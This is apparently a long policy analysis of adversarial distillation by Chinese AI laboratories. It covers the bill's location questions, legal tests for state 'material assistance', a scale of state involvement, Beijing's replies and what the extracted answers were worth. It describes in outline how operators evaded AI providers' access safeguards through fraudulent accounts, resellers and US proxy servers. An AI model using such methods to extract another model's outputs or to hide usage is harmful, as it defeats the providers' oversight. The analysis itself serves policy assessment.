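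A report on who is responsible is best based on the company that commissioned the activity. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, similarly defines adversarial distillation by whom the developer builds the model for, so routing the activity through Tokyo does not affect whether the definition applies. However, the definition covers only models built for foreign adversaries or entities under their jurisdiction. It would therefore exclude the Dubai laboratory working for itself, which H.R. 8283 covers.

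The location of training has become more important since 19 November 2026, when a Commerce Department rule took effect. The rule covers some overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Lin reports that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The analyst Paul Triolo told Voice of America that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on such centres than other Chinese developers, which also use domestic hardware. To apply the rule, officials need to know where the data centre is and where its customer is headquartered, but not which country Claude's answers passed through on their way there.

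The department should therefore give each campaign a row with a separate column for each of these locations, and leave blank any that nobody has established. For most campaigns on the public record, the row would contain the commissioning company and little else.

### Evidence about other countries

All eight companies on the two lists are Chinese. The White House memorandum of April described the foreign entities slightly more broadly, as "principally based in China" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). This implies that some are based elsewhere, but the quoted passage names no other location. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander".

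Google has provided the best evidence that extraction attempts also come from countries other than China. Its threat intelligence group wrote in February that private companies around the world, as well as researchers, had tried to extract Gemini's capabilities, but it did not name the companies or their countries. Fox News reported that Google had also blamed state-aligned actors. Fox probably confused extraction with the report's separate material on state hackers who use Gemini for other purposes, since Google wrote that it had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly. If Google told the department which countries it had in mind, that would do more to answer the bill's question than another count of Chinese accounts.

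The claims about Russia are much weaker. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Bloomberg report, says that distillation "may be helping China and Russia" develop comparable models, but it identifies no Russian developer, campaign or model. One possible explanation is that Russians can download open-weight Chinese models trained partly on outputs from Claude or GPT, and so benefit without querying the American models themselves.

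Russia appears twice in Anthropic's September report, but neither case involves a Russian company distilling Claude. In one, a Russian-speaking operator whose methods fit state espionage used Claude to run hacking campaigns against Ukrainian and other European targets. In the other, DeepSeek relayed requests to Claude from a technician who was handling data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence. The technician apparently thought he was using DeepSeek, so he supplied questions while DeepSeek collected the answers. On the public evidence, the department could report that Russians have used Claude, but it could not list Russia as a source of extraction attacks.

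Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. An American company cannot be an entity of concern, so the findings would not include this case. But it shows that the practice extends beyond China, and that investigators learn about it more readily when a court can make an executive answer questions.

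The absence of countries other than China from the public lists is weak evidence that nobody there is extracting model capabilities. One reason is that American owners have looked hardest at China. Another is that some owners bar all Chinese customers, so a Chinese laboratory usually has to break an access rule before it can query a model, whereas a French laboratory can open an ordinary account and needs to conceal only what it does with the answers.

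### Where the account networks have their offices and servers

The bill also calls for the location of account providers' offices and data centres. Very little public information is available about the offices. Fox News reports that proxy services operate openly in China, and the House committee found several through their websites. But a website in Chinese shows which customers a reseller wants, not where its staff work, which could be Shenzhen, Singapore or Toronto. Anthropic presumably knows the name of MiniMax's shell company and the country where it is registered, but has published neither.

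Slightly more is known about servers, mostly from cases that did not involve distillation. Anthropic describes a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude by sending their requests through American servers. A reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers also used American infrastructure to hide its location. In April 2026, a Chinese dating-app developer that obtained Claude through Chinese resellers sent its requests through an American address.

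Three cases are too few to show what is typical, and Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable. Still, the cases suggest that criminal investigators could find part of the answer by subpoenaing server companies in the United States, even when the reseller's office is in a country that will not cooperate.

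## Whether state agencies give material help

An assessor who has proved that a Chinese company used false accounts must still determine whether the Chinese state helped it. Matter 3 of the assessment covers "agencies or instrumentalities" of listed governments that have given or are giving material assistance to the attackers and account providers identified under matter 1. The U.S. House bill defines neither "material assistance" nor "instrumentality", so the assessor must take their meanings from other American laws.

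### What material assistance requires

Sanctions law is the closest model for defining material help. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 to punish serious hacking from abroad, also covers the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It lets the Treasury freeze the property of anyone who has "materially assisted, sponsored, or provided financial, material, or technological support" for such activity. OFAC's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), the Treasury's rules for applying the order, define this support as almost any kind of property, including money, securities, computers, facilities, false identification and technical information.

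On this test, a ministry gives material assistance if it pays for a laboratory's Claude accounts or lends it a foreign server that hides the laboratory's location. An official who only knows about the accounts, or praises the laboratory in a speech, does not give material assistance because the official has transferred nothing to the laboratory.

The bill is less clear about what the help must be for. It covers assistance "to entities" on the list and does not require that assistance to be connected with an attack. China taxes certified high-technology companies at 15 per cent instead of the usual 25. Read literally, the bill would count the tax authority as helping every certified company on the list, and it would count the state electricity grid as a helper too.

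Sanctions law is narrower. The order covers general help to a person only when the Treasury has already frozen that person's property; otherwise, the support must be for the harmful activity itself. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the support must likewise be for the theft. The State Department first used that act in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

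The department should therefore count only help that contributes in substance to collecting a model's answers or training on them. Including the training is consistent with the order, which covers support for people who knowingly use stolen trade secrets as well as for the thieves. (Whether a model's answers are trade secrets is disputed.)

The bill also does not say whether an agency must know what it is helping. The order's support clause does not require knowledge, but OFAC notes that a 2017 sanctions law aimed partly at Russian cyber activity covers only a person who "knowingly" gives material assistance. A city that paid for a laboratory's servers without knowing about the false accounts would meet the order's standard but not the 2017 law's. For each agency it names, the report should state separately what the agency gave and what it knew.

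### Which bodies belong to the state

A ministry is plainly an agency. A city government probably is too, although the bill refers only to "governments of countries of concern". The status of local governments matters because much of China's support for AI companies comes from cities and provinces. The Communist Party is formally separate from the government, and the army answers to the Party, so a strict reader could exclude both. Congress surely did not intend to exclude them, and it could add a few words to prevent that reading.

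"Instrumentality" is harder, because American law has at least three tests for it:

- **Economic espionage.** The criminal statute covers any organisation that a foreign government has "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated", in the text that FindLaw reproduces.
- **Sovereign immunity.** Justia's *28 U.S.C. § 1603* (2018) gives a narrower definition, under which the body must be an organ of the state or the state must own most of its shares.
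- **Foreign bribery.** Lincoln (2025), in *Crafting a Clearer Definition of “Instrumentality” After United States v. Esquenazi*, explains that the bribery statute has no definition, so the government relies on a fact-based test from a 2014 appeal. That test covers a body that the government controls and that performs a function the government treats as its own.

According to the law firm Willkie, control under the bribery test depends on facts such as who can hire and dismiss the directors, who takes the profits and who provides the funding. Evidence about function includes whether the body receives subsidies, whether it has a monopoly and whether the public sees it as doing the government's work. The National Law Review notes that the court declined to treat every state-owned body as an instrumentality.

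| Body | Espionage test | Immunity test | Bribery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned telephone company | Yes | If the state itself owns most of the shares | Probably |
| Public university | Yes | Probably, as an organ of the state | Probably |
| Investment fund that a city controls | Yes | Depends on who owns the majority | Probably |
| Private laboratory with a 5 per cent state shareholding | Not on that fact alone | No | No |

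One long-running case shows how much the choice of definition can matter. American prosecutors accused four companies in China's Pangang group of trying to steal DuPont's method for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The indictment called them foreign instrumentalities under the espionage statute. The companies agreed that they belonged to the Chinese state and claimed immunity from prosecution on that basis. The trial judge considered the differences between the espionage and immunity statutes' definitions "not material", according to the earlier ruling on FindLaw. But the appeal court found that the companies had not shown majority state ownership, which the National Law Review describes as a requirement of the immunity statute. They could therefore be charged as instrumentalities under one statute without proving that they were instrumentalities under the other. The indictment survived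 again in April 2025, when Judge Collins (2025), in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, rejected another claim of immunity.

The espionage definition suits the review best, because Congress wrote it for theft that benefits foreign governments. It is also the broadest of the three. The Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* lists associations and commercial firms among the bodies the definition can cover. The department should therefore publish who owns and controls each body it names, so that readers can tell a ministry from a company partly owned by a city fund.

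### A scale of state involvement

Governments can be involved in private wrongdoing to very different degrees. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, argued that policymakers often need to know which country to blame more than which machine or person carried out a cyberattack. He proposed a ten-step scale of state responsibility. At one end, a government forbids attacks from its territory and helps to stop them. At the other, its own forces attack alongside private groups. An adapted version for model extraction would have seven steps:

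| Step | Example | Closest category on Healey's scale | Material assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | No official knows that a laboratory is buying Claude accounts | None | No |
| Awareness | An official learns about the accounts | None | No |
| Tolerance | A regulator could close a transfer station but leaves it open | State-ignored | No |
| General encouragement | A ministry urges factories to use distilled models | None, unless it encourages the extraction itself | No |
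| Funding or computing | A city pays for a laboratory's accounts or servers | State-shaped | Yes, if linked to the extraction |
| Tasking | A ministry orders a laboratory to collect Claude's answers | State-ordered | Usually, because orders tend to come with money |
| Direct operation | An intelligence agency runs the accounts itself | State-executed | Only if it shares the answers with a listed company |

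The last two steps are more serious than funding but fit the word "assistance" less well. A ministry that ordered a laboratory to collect answers but gave it nothing would have directed the attack without, strictly speaking, assisting it. An agency that ran its own accounts would itself be an attacker under matter 1. The department should still report both in its answer to matter 3, because Congress would presumably want to know about an order as well as a grant.

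An agency can also take a later step without taking the earlier ones, as when a city unknowingly funds extraction. The think tank interface applies the label "state-backed" to everything from "state-encouraged" to "state-integrated" on Healey's scale, so a reader could not tell whether a minister had approved a "state-backed" campaign or a minister's staff had run it.

Material assistance is a lower threshold than state responsibility in international law. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" before it treats a private group's acts as a state's own. Chatham House (2026), in a study of Russia's use of private hackers, explains that funding a group, suggesting targets, tolerating the group or encouraging it from a distance does not meet this test by itself. If a ministry paid for a laboratory's accounts and let it choose the questions, the department could name the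 ministry under matter 3, but the United States would have trouble proving that China itself had carried out the extraction.

A political promise comes closer to the bill's test. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. Proof that a ministry had knowingly paid for extraction would give Washington grounds to accuse China of breaking this promise, though Beijing would reply that distillation is not theft.

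### What the government knew

The September advisory contains the strongest official American statement on the state's role. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the six named companies extracted billions of tokens "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that the AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Both phrases put the government at the second step of the scale, which is not material assistance.

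If the agencies used "likely" as American intelligence analysts do, they put the probability that the government knew at 55 to 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that it did not. The agencies do not identify the officials who knew or say when those officials found out, although matter 3 requires the names of particular agencies.

What the officials knew, and when, also matters. Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, so Chinese officials almost certainly knew about the allegations from then on. But the advisory's sentence covers activity since late 2024, and the same officials may not have known in early 2025 that anyone was buying false accounts.

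In July, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that developers were collecting output from leading American models, three people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The officials warned that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct was theft, but made no concrete commitments. The account, carried by The Straits Times, gives only the American side, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters.

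The Chengdu talks make it hard for Beijing to claim ignorance after July, but they are weaker evidence that it tolerated the campaigns. To establish that, an assessor would need to show that regulators knew of a particular campaign, could have stopped it and did nothing. Most of the campaigns with published dates had ended by the end of July. Anthropic's October figures imply that distillers were still trying to collect answers, but the figures do not identify any company that Beijing could have stopped.

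The case that the Chinese state tolerates the activity is stronger for account networks. Transfer stations advertise openly and mostly break China's own rules on AI services, yet Qian found that the authorities usually leave small operators alone. That may be deliberate, or the police may have more urgent work. American regulators also leave many small illegal businesses alone.

### What Chinese policy encourages

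According to The Straits Times, the government documents in the Reuters review published on 17 November encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. The most important is a package on AI in manufacturing that eight national agencies issued in January 2026. It includes guidance supporting training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have also encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power.

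A factory can follow this guidance without any American model. Suppose a car-parts maker in Ningbo wants a small model that recognises faulty welds from inspectors' notes. It can download a large Qwen model, have it label 50,000 notes and train a small model on the labels. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models for such uses, so the factory does not need a false account with an American developer. The January package therefore encourages distillation rather than extraction, and it belongs at the fourth step of the scale, general encouragement.

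The package may still have increased demand for answers from American models, because a developer told to improve small models will look for the best teacher model available. An agency that foresaw this and said nothing would be closer to tolerating extraction. An assessor would need drafts, minutes or a participant's account to show that the agency foresaw it.

One detail in the review counts against the possibility that the state ordered the collection. Developers reportedly asked the industry ministry for guidance on using foreign models, and a company that the ministry had ordered to collect Claude's answers would have had little reason to ask. However, the companies that asked may not be the ones on the American lists, and another agency could have given the orders. The ministry did not respond to Reuters, but its answer to the developers would be more useful to an assessor than the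 published policies. If the ministry told them that organised collection through foreign accounts was acceptable, the state would have encouraged extraction specifically.

### Computing, investment, universities and the army

Subsidised computing is the most common kind of practical help. Shanghai and other Chinese cities give AI companies vouchers that pay part of their data-centre bills. Computers count as support under the sanctions rules, so the review would only have to link the subsidy to extraction. Collecting Claude's answers uses little of a laboratory's own computing power, because Claude runs on machines that Anthropic owns or rents. Training a model on those answers uses much more. If a city voucher paid for that training, the city materially contributed to the use of the stolen answers, whether or not it knew, but it did not if the voucher paid for the same company's speech-recognition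 service instead.

State investment is harder to trace because money is interchangeable. In March 2025 Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included two funds backed by the city of Hangzhou. Anthropic dates the Zhipu campaign it reported to June and July 2026, more than a year later. The investment may have paid for salaries, servers or Claude accounts, and it freed other money for whichever of these it did not cover. The same reasoning would make every investor, state or private, a contributor to everything the company does.

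A rough calculation suggests that the accounts are too cheap for general state funding to make much difference. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July 2026. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $7.6 million at the official price, or about $1 million at the price Qian reports for transfer stations. Alibaba, whose annual revenue is more than $130 billion, did not need a state grant to pay for them. A smaller laboratory might depend on state investors to survive, but the accounts would still be a small part of its costs.

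An investor's conduct is better evidence of material help than its shareholding. If a city fund had a seat on the board and approved a budget with a line for "overseas model data", the fund would have given money and probably known what it was for. Without a record of such conduct, the department should list the investment as background, not as assistance.

The review could make findings about public universities that are correct but misleading. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a public university under the Ministry of Education, so it is probably an instrumentality. In February 2026, according to The Straits Times, its researchers and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. If the researchers broke OpenAI's terms and the review listed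 Meituan as an attacker, the department could report that an instrumentality of the Chinese government had helped an attacker.

That sentence would suggest a government operation to most readers. The professors may have chosen the project themselves, as professors at the state-owned University of California do. Researchers at the professors' university warned in their 2024 paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original innovation, which does not read like a defence of official policy. The department could avoid this problem by putting public universities in a separate group and stating whether any ministry commissioned the work. A grant application that proposed to collect o1's answers would be enough to show this, but a grant for "research on language models" would not.

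**Military customers** connect a company to the state, but usually the company is helping the military, not receiving help from it. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. If that is true, it bears on how much extraction could harm national security, but it does not show that the army helped DeepSeek extract anything. An army that buys a finished model is a customer, even if its payments make the company richer. But if the army paid a company to develop a model and the contract's specification called for training data from Claude, the contract would be evidence of both funding and tasking.

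### The argument that the line is thin

Many American officials would object that these distinctions assume companies can refuse the government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Large private companies have Communist Party committees and can face heavy penalties from regulators, who fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in 2021 for abusing its market position. If national leaders say that China must catch up in AI and that computing power is scarce, an executive of such a company can work out what would please them and may act on it, without any ministry issuing a written order that outsiders could discover.

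The argument does weaken the value of missing documents. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some agency secretly ordered the extraction, and a 5 per cent chance that such an order would leave a trace in the public records Reuters searched. Finding no trace lowers the probability of an order only slightly:

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.19$$

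But the argument cannot replace evidence that an agency helped. The intelligence law concerns help that companies owe the state, while matter 3 concerns help that the state gives companies. Party committees and fines show only that officials could have directed a company. If that power were enough, every act by every large Chinese company would count as state-assisted, and the department could answer matter 3 without investigating.

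Commercial motives also explain the known facts well. Claude's answers are cheap, better models attract customers, and the laboratories compete fiercely. Chatham House (2026) notes that public evidence on Russian hacking groups often shows that a group's aims match the state's, but not that the state gave it a task. Matching aims are even weaker evidence of state involvement here. A hacker who attacks a Ukrainian hospital gains little money, so his choice of target suggests a political motive, but a Chinese laboratory has commercial reasons to want a better model whatever Beijing thinks.

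### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government rejects the American account entirely. Its Commerce Ministry made the fullest case on 27 July, after American officials had talked of sanctions. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations unfounded, without basis in fact or law, and an example of "AI hegemony". The ministry argued that:

- Chinese companies have long invested in basic research;
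- Chinese models came out at around the same time as leading American ones, and some lead the world in certain fields;
- many American AI companies have themselves distilled Chinese models;
- some American multinationals describe distillation as a common industry practice;
- nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to open Chinese models.

The ministry replied to the advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique through which models around the world learn from one another. The ministry said that calling it an attack showed American anxiety and a double standard, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States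 acted against Chinese companies. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* quotes a separate response from the Foreign Ministry, which urged Washington to honour the consensus between the two countries' leaders and stop making false accusations. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) also reports the Foreign Ministry's rejection.

Beijing is right that distillation is common and that the agencies published no evidence with their findings. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because many Chinese developers release their weights under licences that permit distillation. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows it, so an American start-up may train on R1's answers. The Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts to get answers they had no permission to train on, and Beijing does not explain the accounts in any of these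 replies. Its point about release dates also does little to help its case, because a laboratory can train on last year's Claude and release its model on the same day as this year's.

The ministries also do not address what Chinese officials knew. The most direct answer on the state's role comes from an academic, Liu Wei of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who told the Global Times that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the government and the military to justify more sanctions. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats an investment or a military sale as proof of state help, but not of the advisory's more modest judgment on awareness.

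Beijing's public defence of the companies does not by itself make the state responsible for their conduct. International law holds a state responsible for conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own, but Chatham House distinguishes this from mere support or endorsement. China has defended distillation in general and denied the specific accusations, so it has not adopted the conduct.

### Evidence that would move the finding

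On the public evidence, the department could write:

Chinese government agencies almost certainly knew of the American allegations by July 2026. At least one agency likely knew about the extraction itself, but the public record does not show which one or when it learned. Chinese policy encourages distillation in general, but there is no public evidence that an agency ordered, paid for or ran the extraction of American models. Confidence in the judgment about awareness is low because the evidence behind it is classified.

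Developers' filings with the Cyberspace Administration could show what one agency knew. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require training data to come from lawful sources, and developers of services offered to the public must go through a security assessment. If Moonshot's filing described data from Claude, the agency had a chance to notice. If Moonshot concealed the source, that would be evidence that it expected officials to object and that the agency did not know.

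The United States could test whether Beijing tolerates transfer stations by giving Chinese regulators a file on five of them, with their addresses, payment accounts and evidence of stolen cards. If all five were still open six months later, the case that Beijing tolerates them would be much stronger. Closures would weaken that case, though the operators might reopen under new names. The file should leave out anything that reveals how model owners detect accounts, because the regulators might pass it on. The test would provide little evidence of how Beijing treats a company as important as Alibaba.

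To raise the finding to material assistance, investigators would need to link a particular agency to a particular campaign. A ministry's payment to a reseller would not be enough by itself, but an invoice for 100,000 worked solutions delivered to a laboratory would be strong evidence. Records from a state data centre could show that it hosted the training run, and messages with its managers could show whether they knew what the data was. A finding of tasking, meaning that the agency ordered the campaign, would require evidence of the instruction itself or at least two witnesses who did not get the story from each other.

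Some evidence would lower the finding. An internal order from a regulator telling laboratories to stop would undermine the case for tolerance, especially if it came before the Chengdu talks. So would a prosecution in China for selling fraudulent accounts to a laboratory. If American intelligence agencies had good access to the relevant ministries and still found no discussion of the accounts before February 2026, the judgment that the government knew from the start would need revising. Classified evidence could also raise the finding by several steps at once. The department should then state the new step in the unclassified report, even if the proof has to stay in the annex.

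## What the extraction was worth, and what harm it did

The answer to the bill's question about economic and security consequences depends on how much the extracted answers improved the student model. To measure the improvement, an assessor has to compare the student with the model its developer would have trained without the extracted answers, and that model does not exist.

### The model nobody trained

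Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou trains a model partly on Claude's answers and releases it in July, when it solves 80 per cent of the problems in a coding test. Without those answers, it would have solved 72 per cent in July and reached 80 per cent in October. The extraction gained the laboratory eight percentage points, or three months. Months are usually the better unit, because American chip controls are meant to keep a lead for as long as possible. Mahmood, testifying to the House China committee, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the gap would have been nine months without extraction, extraction took two months off the American lead.

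Without Claude, the laboratory would still have made progress. It could have paid people to write solutions, or generated them with its own older model or another developer's open-weight model. Extraction is more valuable when such substitutes are poor, and Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* describes a Chinese team that tried local data vendors and found the quality too low to be worth the time. But Chinese open-weight models have improved since then, so a laboratory that lost access to Claude in late 2026 had better substitute teacher models than one that lost it in 2024.

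CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains why nobody can directly measure the difference the extracted data made. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the developer's training data nor the complete set of extracted answers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A smaller experiment is feasible. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published the weights of V3 and Kimi K2 from before post-training, and Anthropic may still hold some of the answers it sent to accounts it flagged. An outside laboratory could train one copy of a published model on those answers and another on the same number of answers from an open-weight teacher, then compare the two. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, proposed a similar experiment that would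 distil different teachers into newly pre-trained models. The result would cover only post-training and would depend on how skilfully the experimenters used the data, but it would be better evidence than anything now public.

### What a student learns from answers

Distillation originally meant training a model to match the probability a teacher model gives to every possible next token. A developer working through an API cannot do this because the API returns only the tokens the teacher chose, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in his newsletter Interconnects. Training on those tokens can still improve a model a good deal. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected a Gemini model's reasoning on 1,000 hard questions and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on it, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The trained model correctly answered 15 of the 30 problems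 of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, up from 8 before the training.

A thousand examples contain very little mathematics. Qwen's pre-training had presumably covered the necessary methods, and the examples taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of this. Training the same Qwen model on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 per cent compared with training on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy far more.

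How much a student gains also depends on the model it starts from. In its January 2025 technical report on R1, DeepSeek trained several Qwen models on the same set of about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1 or its precursors. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and the scores are percentages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
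|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the technique as transferring capability "with minimal performance loss". That description roughly fits the largest student model's results in mathematics, but not the smallest's, although both were trained on the same data. The smaller models had too little capacity, or had learned too little in pre-training, to make full use of the data.

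The same DeepSeek report gives limited evidence of how the 32-billion-parameter model would have performed without a teacher. DeepSeek also trained the model without one, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME, about 26 points below the distilled one. Less than two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that scored 79.5 per cent, and credited reinforcement learning for the result. If Alibaba is right, the teacher's answers gave DeepSeek's model a large advantage for a few weeks. But Alibaba did not disclose what it used for the first stage of training, so a teacher may have contributed there too.

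DeepSeek was using its own model, so it could see all of the reasoning. A laboratory extracting answers from Claude often gets summaries or incomplete reasoning, and its student model may already be nearly as good as Claude. Lambert calls the benefits "very jagged" because a laboratory with no training pipeline for some skill can gain a lot from a few answers, while in other cases a particular teacher model's answers sometimes make the student worse. The transfer can also be narrow, as in the 2026 fingerprint experiment, where the marks appeared only in the students' mathematics answers.

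A developer that distills another model still has to pre-train its own, which takes far more text and computing than distillation supplies. Reinforcement learning also has to use the student model's own attempts, which Claude can grade but not generate. Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the computing. Distillation also does not provide the chips, or the software that keeps thousands of them working together for weeks.

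### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The belief that Chinese developers get American results for a fraction of the price rests largely on one number, $5.576 million, which Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* traces to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

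The figure covers the training of V3, the model from which DeepSeek later built R1. It leaves out earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek's report acknowledges. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek*, the consultancy SemiAnalysis puts the company's hardware at about $1.6 billion. Both numbers could be right, since the first is the rent for about eight weeks' work and the second is the price of equipment that DeepSeek uses for everything it does.

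NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. They give no estimate of that cost, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented no independent accounting.

CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's fine-tuning data came to 6.4 billion tokens. If DeepSeek had bought them all from OpenAI's o1 at the list price of $60 per million, it would have paid $384,000, or 7 per cent of the published figure. This is a rough upper limit on the purchase price. The research and trial runs omitted from the published figure probably cost much more. By "true cost", however, the agencies may mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without an American model to learn from. That amount could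 be very large, and estimating it depends on the same counterfactual as before.

### What 16 million exchanges cost

Anthropic's February disclosure of 16 million exchanges allows a similar sum. If the average answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the three laboratories collected 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million, the official price would have been $800,000. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which raises the total considerably:

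| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | At $25 per million | At a transfer station's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $800,000 | $112,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $4 million | $560,000 |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $10 million | $1.4 million |

The last column uses the price Qian reports, about 14 cents for a dollar's worth of access. None of the figures includes the prompts, which model owners also charge for.

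These sums approximate the cost of collecting the answers but are a poor guide to their value. A 2,000-token answer costs 5 cents, while a specialist might charge $100 to write the same solution. At that rate, 16 million solutions would cost $1.6 billion, but no laboratory would have bought so many at that price, so the higher figure is no better a guide. The answers were worth what they added to the student model, which might be close to nothing for a set that made the model worse.

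The volume is a little more informative. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open American model, and he thinks a set ten times larger would have been reasonable. He estimates that the February campaigns collected enough to matter in post-training, but he thinks DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Some campaigns, however, used Claude to clean or grade other data, which takes many tokens and leaves little of Claude's text in the final training set. A token count can overstate or understate the importance of that work.

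### How much of the progress came from distillation

Several officials and experts have offered an overall judgement. Helen Toner (2026) gave hers in April, as head of CSET, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. SCSP, a Washington think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* in October. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published a joint report on the use of Chinese models in the United States.

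| Who | Judgement on distillation | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI | The core of six companies' development strategy | Scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| American official quoted by The Straits Times | The main reason the gap has narrowed | None given |
| Two people familiar with Chinese developers, in the same article | One factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design | Knowledge of the developers' operations |
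| Toner | Helps, but is unlikely to be the primary factor | Public disclosures up to April |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Much of the apparent progress rests on it | Federal findings, company documents and briefings |
| SCSP | Benchmarks cannot separate it from Chinese engineering | Epoch AI's index of model performance |

The agencies infer from the companies' effort that the extraction was important. CNAS reasons similarly, writing that if distillation were not benefiting these firms "it would be a remarkable strategic error". The prices above weaken that inference, because a company that spends $100 million on a model can sensibly spend another million on answers that improve it slightly. The campaigns are good evidence that the companies expected some benefit, but not that they expected a large one.

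The dates do not fit the American official's claim very well. On SCSP's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns they describe from late 2024, by which time most of that fall had probably happened. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies say four of the companies were distilling American models that autumn. Either undiscovered extraction in 2023 and 2024 was very productive, or something else closed most of the gap. Extraction may still have had an effect, since the gap might have reached 15 points without it.

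The most recent comparison supports the official's view more. SCSP scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. K3 came out in July 2026, after two months in which Anthropic says Moonshot was collecting Claude's answers. Toner and Lambert's estimates covered the 16 million exchanges known by April. Anthropic has since reported about twelve times as many, so the estimates may be too low for 2026.

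Comparing particular skills does not resolve the disagreement either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS notes that distillation would produce this pattern, because programming is easy to extract, but that the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

The public record best supports Toner's judgement that distillation let some developers shorten or skip parts of post-training. Nobody has publicly shown that it accounts for most of their progress, though the agencies may have classified evidence that it does. The agencies also claim that distillation significantly shortened these companies' development times. That claim would be much easier to test if they said how many months it saved for even one model.

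### The delays of November 2026

Model owners made extraction harder in late 2026, so Chinese releases from that period offer a rough test of what it was worth. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November, says that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month and missed the date. One person familiar with the company partly blamed the delay on better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more.

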